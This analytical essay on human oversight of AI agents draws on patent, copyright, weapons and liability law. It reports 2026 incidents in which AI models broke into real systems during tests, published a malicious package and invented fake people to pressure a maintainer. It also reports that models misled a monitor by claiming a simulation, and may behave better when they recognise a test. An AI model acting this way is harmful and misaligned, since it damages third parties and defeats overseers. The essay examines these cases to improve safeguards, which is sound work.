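Copyright and patent law reward people for creating things, so judges look at what a person contributed. Contribution is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent to reorder medicines. The pharmacist who wrote its ordering rules contributed a lot to every order, but may be on holiday when the agent cancels an order for insulin. A night manager who had no part in writing the rules can still notice the cancellation and reverse it.

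For overseeing AI agents, the knowledge that patent law requires of an inventor is more useful than the credit it gives. A chemist who has conceived a molecule knows exactly what it is, and a person who knows an order that well has a good chance of spotting what is wrong with it. The measures from weapons law need less adapting because, like oversight of agents, they exist to protect third parties, though they would be excessive for an agent that only sorts invoices.

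Copyright and patent tests are also applied to finished work, by which time it may be too late to notice the problem in the insulin example. Later judgement can still change what people do beforehand. Chinese creators, for instance, keep their drafts because others have lost in court without them. This works when mistakes are common and fairly minor, but it is much less useful if the first mistake is a disaster.

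### What records can show

Incidents at Anthropic provide good evidence about records. In July 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. By September, it had found a fourth incident among runs that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

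Without those transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Records of an agent's actions are therefore valuable even months later.

But people can't read all the transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an automated first pass had picked out. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. Checking the record therefore means relying on one AI system to read another's work, and the agent's explanations can mislead the system that reads them. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring programs on the most serious incident, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. Without that written reasoning, the program flagged about 50%.

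Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake in July, when they relied largely on what the models had written to report what the models had believed. In September, the company said it should have avoided such strong claims. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

American courts don't rely on an inventor's own account without independent evidence, and reviewers could treat an agent's account of itself the same way. They should still keep the account, because in another of the incidents Anthropic's program would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't written down the harm it had done.

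Records reveal less about the people involved, including whether an approver thought about a request.

Another problem is that the interested party usually does the checking. States review their own weapons, patent applicants name their own inventors, and Anthropic investigated its own models. The obvious remedy is an outside reviewer such as METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one of the company's reports on terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose that evidence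 had been redacted.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for eight weeks or longer, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't seem to have published its findings as of early December. The investigation involves more scrutiny than armies or patent applicants usually accept, but it is voluntary, and another company could refuse.

### When the agent is faster or more capable than its supervisor

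The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A person who read a random 1% of those runs would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Before July, Anthropic generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for finding common faults, but it can miss an agent's most harmful actions, which may be very rare.

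By spring 2026, Anthropic was already creating practice tasks for training its models faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to rule on each one, and the reviewers wrongly dismissed some as false alarms. In April, the company froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. A supervisor who can't keep up can therefore slow the agents down, although this costs money and a competitor may not do the same.

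Slowing down doesn't help a supervisor who would never understand the work. If an agent designs better antennas than any engineer, an engineer may miss a subtle flaw even with more time. Limiting the agent's powers can still help, because the supervisor needs to understand what the agent could affect but doesn't need to match its skill.

This reply is weaker for more capable agents, which may find ways past their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic also expects auditing to get harder, partly because models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

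Understanding is therefore the hardest requirement to meet as the number of agents grows. One person can set limits for a thousand agents, but nobody can understand everything they produce, so a company has to reserve that effort for the most important results.

### What each field could lend

Applicants to the Copyright Office must state which material they didn't create, and a company could keep a similar record of which decisions people made and which it left to its agents. The pharmacy's record would show that the pharmacist chose the suppliers and the minimum stock of each medicine, while the agent chose the quantities. It would also show which decisions nobody had made, such as whether the agent may cancel an order, so someone could notice the omission before the agent cancels one.

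A company could take from patent law the idea of a named person who understands the result. Before the agent switched the hospital to a different brand of insulin, that person would have to explain what was changing and why. They would need to understand each important change separately, just as the 2024 patent guidance looked at each claim separately, because someone approving a month's orders all at once could easily miss the one that matters.

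The weapons drafts offer limits on scope and duration, an assessment of the likely effects, and a way to stop the system in time. Under such limits, the agent could spend up to a fixed sum each day with approved suppliers and couldn't touch emergency stocks. The pharmacist would work out beforehand what would happen if the agent ordered nothing for a weekend. For the stop to work, somebody must get a warning early enough to use it, and the pharmacy must be able to manage without the agent. Staff could test the second condition by switching the agent off on a quiet afternoon.

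Some of these requirements deserve more effort than others. A small business might reasonably skip the named expert if its agent's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. The limits are still worth setting because they take little effort.

### Meaningful human control outside weapons

Researchers had already begun to extend meaningful human control beyond weapons. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues build on the tracking and tracing conditions and propose four properties for AI systems in general, using automated vehicles and AI-assisted hiring as examples:

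- People explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate, and it stays within them.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of what they are dealing with.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

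The properties overlap considerably with the borrowed standards, since defining the situations resembles limiting scope and the links would require records. Requiring responsibility to match control adds to those standards. If the night manager has no authority to reverse the agent's orders, the hospital must either grant that authority or stop holding the manager responsible. This would protect people from becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The properties, like the phrase they explain, don't set a threshold, so a company would still have to decide how much control is enough.

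*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a book chapter on the same idea, proposes that accountability becomes clear if people can prove they fulfilled their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. This would be fair to careful staff, but it would also give a company a reason to collect proof instead of improving its oversight, unless someone outside the company decides what "reasonable" means.

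Governments have started to use the phrase too. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched guidance for companies that use AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) calls for "meaningful human control and oversight over agentic AI". Under the guidance's four parts, organisations should limit what agents can do and which tools and data they can reach, set checkpoints that require human approval, test the agents and control their access to outside services, and inform and train the people who use them.

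Some details of Singapore's framework for agentic AI address familiar weaknesses. The framework ties each agent to a supervising user or department that authorises its actions, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the framework also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

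The audits may be the most valuable part. MDDI recognises that people trust a system too much once it has been reliable for a while, and a checkpoint does little good if the reviewer approves everything. An organisation could audit its approvers by occasionally slipping in a bad request, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Singapore updated the framework on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), but it still largely lets companies choose their own checkpoints and judge their own results.

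### The borrowed standards and the 2026 test incidents

The Claude incidents are a good test case for these standards because the people involved had thought about safety and had intended to isolate the models. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the machines connected. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks because the exercises were meant to measure what they could do.

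Seven runs led to break-ins, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke in, then stopped when it recognised that its target was real. In the earliest incident, from January, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

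| Borrowed standard | What happened | Breached? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of human choices | Transcripts survived, but nobody had chosen to connect the machines | Partly |
| A named person understands the result | Neither company knew about the connection until July | Yes |
| Limit on scope | The instructions didn't limit where to search, and the intended isolation failed | Yes |
| Limit on duration | Runs lasted up to 34 hours | Unclear |
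| Anticipated effects | The companies expected nothing to leave the test environment | Yes |
| Working stop | Nobody was watching for trouble as the runs took place | Yes |

The failure to enforce the limit on scope mattered most, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The companies had intended to set such a limit but didn't make sure it worked. Like the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, the rules Anthropic adopted in August call for testing beforehand. Under these rules, organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models should verify the isolation before every evaluation and have the model look for a way out under close human supervision.

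Anthropic also wants the instructions to define the scope as an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a fact ("You do not have internet access"). The change is sensible because the old statement was false, and the models could use it to explain away signs that their targets were real. But a written limit may not be enough. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, but Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

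The companies could presumably have ended any run at once, but they had no reason to because they didn't know what was happening. Control in this sense depends on information, as it does for a commander who could recall a missile but doesn't hear about the refugees. The companies also couldn't count on the models to stop themselves. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model had backed off, the model backed off again in only about 5% of attempts.

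In the strangest case, the model couldn't abandon its task. The American directive would require an autonomous weapon in a similar position to stop or ask an operator for further input. An AI agent needs an equivalent way to hand a task back to someone who is available to take it.

Automated checks could have stopped some of the agents' actions. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. It also reports that the live monitors it has built since the incidents reliably catch such behaviour. That is encouraging, though new kinds of failure are harder to catch than known ones.

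Better-behaved models would also help. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures are a first step toward anticipating effects, but the models correctly believed they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

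In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the agent invented fake people to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

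AISI had made a deliberate choice about access, so the record of human choices was better than in the other incidents. But its expectations about the effects were out of date, because it had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI needed the kind of rule that the states in Geneva dropped from their text, which called for a new review after significant changes.

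The stop worked, but it came three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July. A human reviewer prevented harm by refusing the code. The reviewer had the competence and authority to say no and resisted the pressure, but had no part in AISI's oversight and hadn't agreed to act as its safeguard. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

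### Responsibility without control

Incidents like these have "raised questions about liability", according to The Record. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had built the environments. Lawmakers could require that approach by making whoever deploys an AI agent liable for the harm it causes, instead of measuring how much a person did.

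Agency law, which covers people who act for others, already has a similar rule. An employer generally has to pay for harm an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee with care. AI agents don't fit the rule exactly, because a legal agent has to be a person, and courts tend to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. The result can still be much the same. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline's conduct mattered, because the tribunal based its decision on the airline's lack of reasonable care.

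Agency law also considers control. Employers usually aren't liable for independent contractors, largely because they have less right to direct how a contractor works. A court can find that an employer had this right without finding that anyone was watching the work at the time. For an AI agent, the right to direct its work is easier to establish than whether its supervisor was paying attention.

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he hadn't been careless himself. His position closely resembles that of a company whose contractor leaves a test environment open, though courts have since narrowed the rule and might not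 apply it to software.

The main advantage of strict liability is that courts don't have to reconstruct what people knew. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers omitting those exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. In a negligence case, lawyers could argue for months about whether that choice was reasonable at the time. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the agent caused the damage.

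Strict liability also avoids the incentive to employ a token human that Article 22 of the GDPR can create. A company that has to pay for harm whether or not a human approved the action saves money only if the approver catches mistakes. Its insurer might insist on limits, logs and a tested way to stop the agents before covering them, and would then also have a financial interest in whether those safeguards work.

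Liability has serious gaps, however. Victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, and two of the organisations in the Claude incidents hadn't noticed theirs. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records and then told the victims, but liability might discourage companies from searching. Lawmakers could require companies to report incidents and set lower fines for those that come forward, while still making them compensate the victims.

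It may also be unclear who should pay for a harmful action, since one company can train the model, another build the tools and a third give the instructions. From 9 December 2026 the EU's revised rules on defective products cover software, and a victim needn't prove that the maker was careless. But they must still show that the product was defective, and the rules compensate only individuals, so they wouldn't help a company that an AI agent had broken into.

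Some harm is too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and money can't restore a life. In war, victims may have no practical way to claim compensation. American law lets people sue the federal government over some negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country, so the families in Minab could hardly use it.
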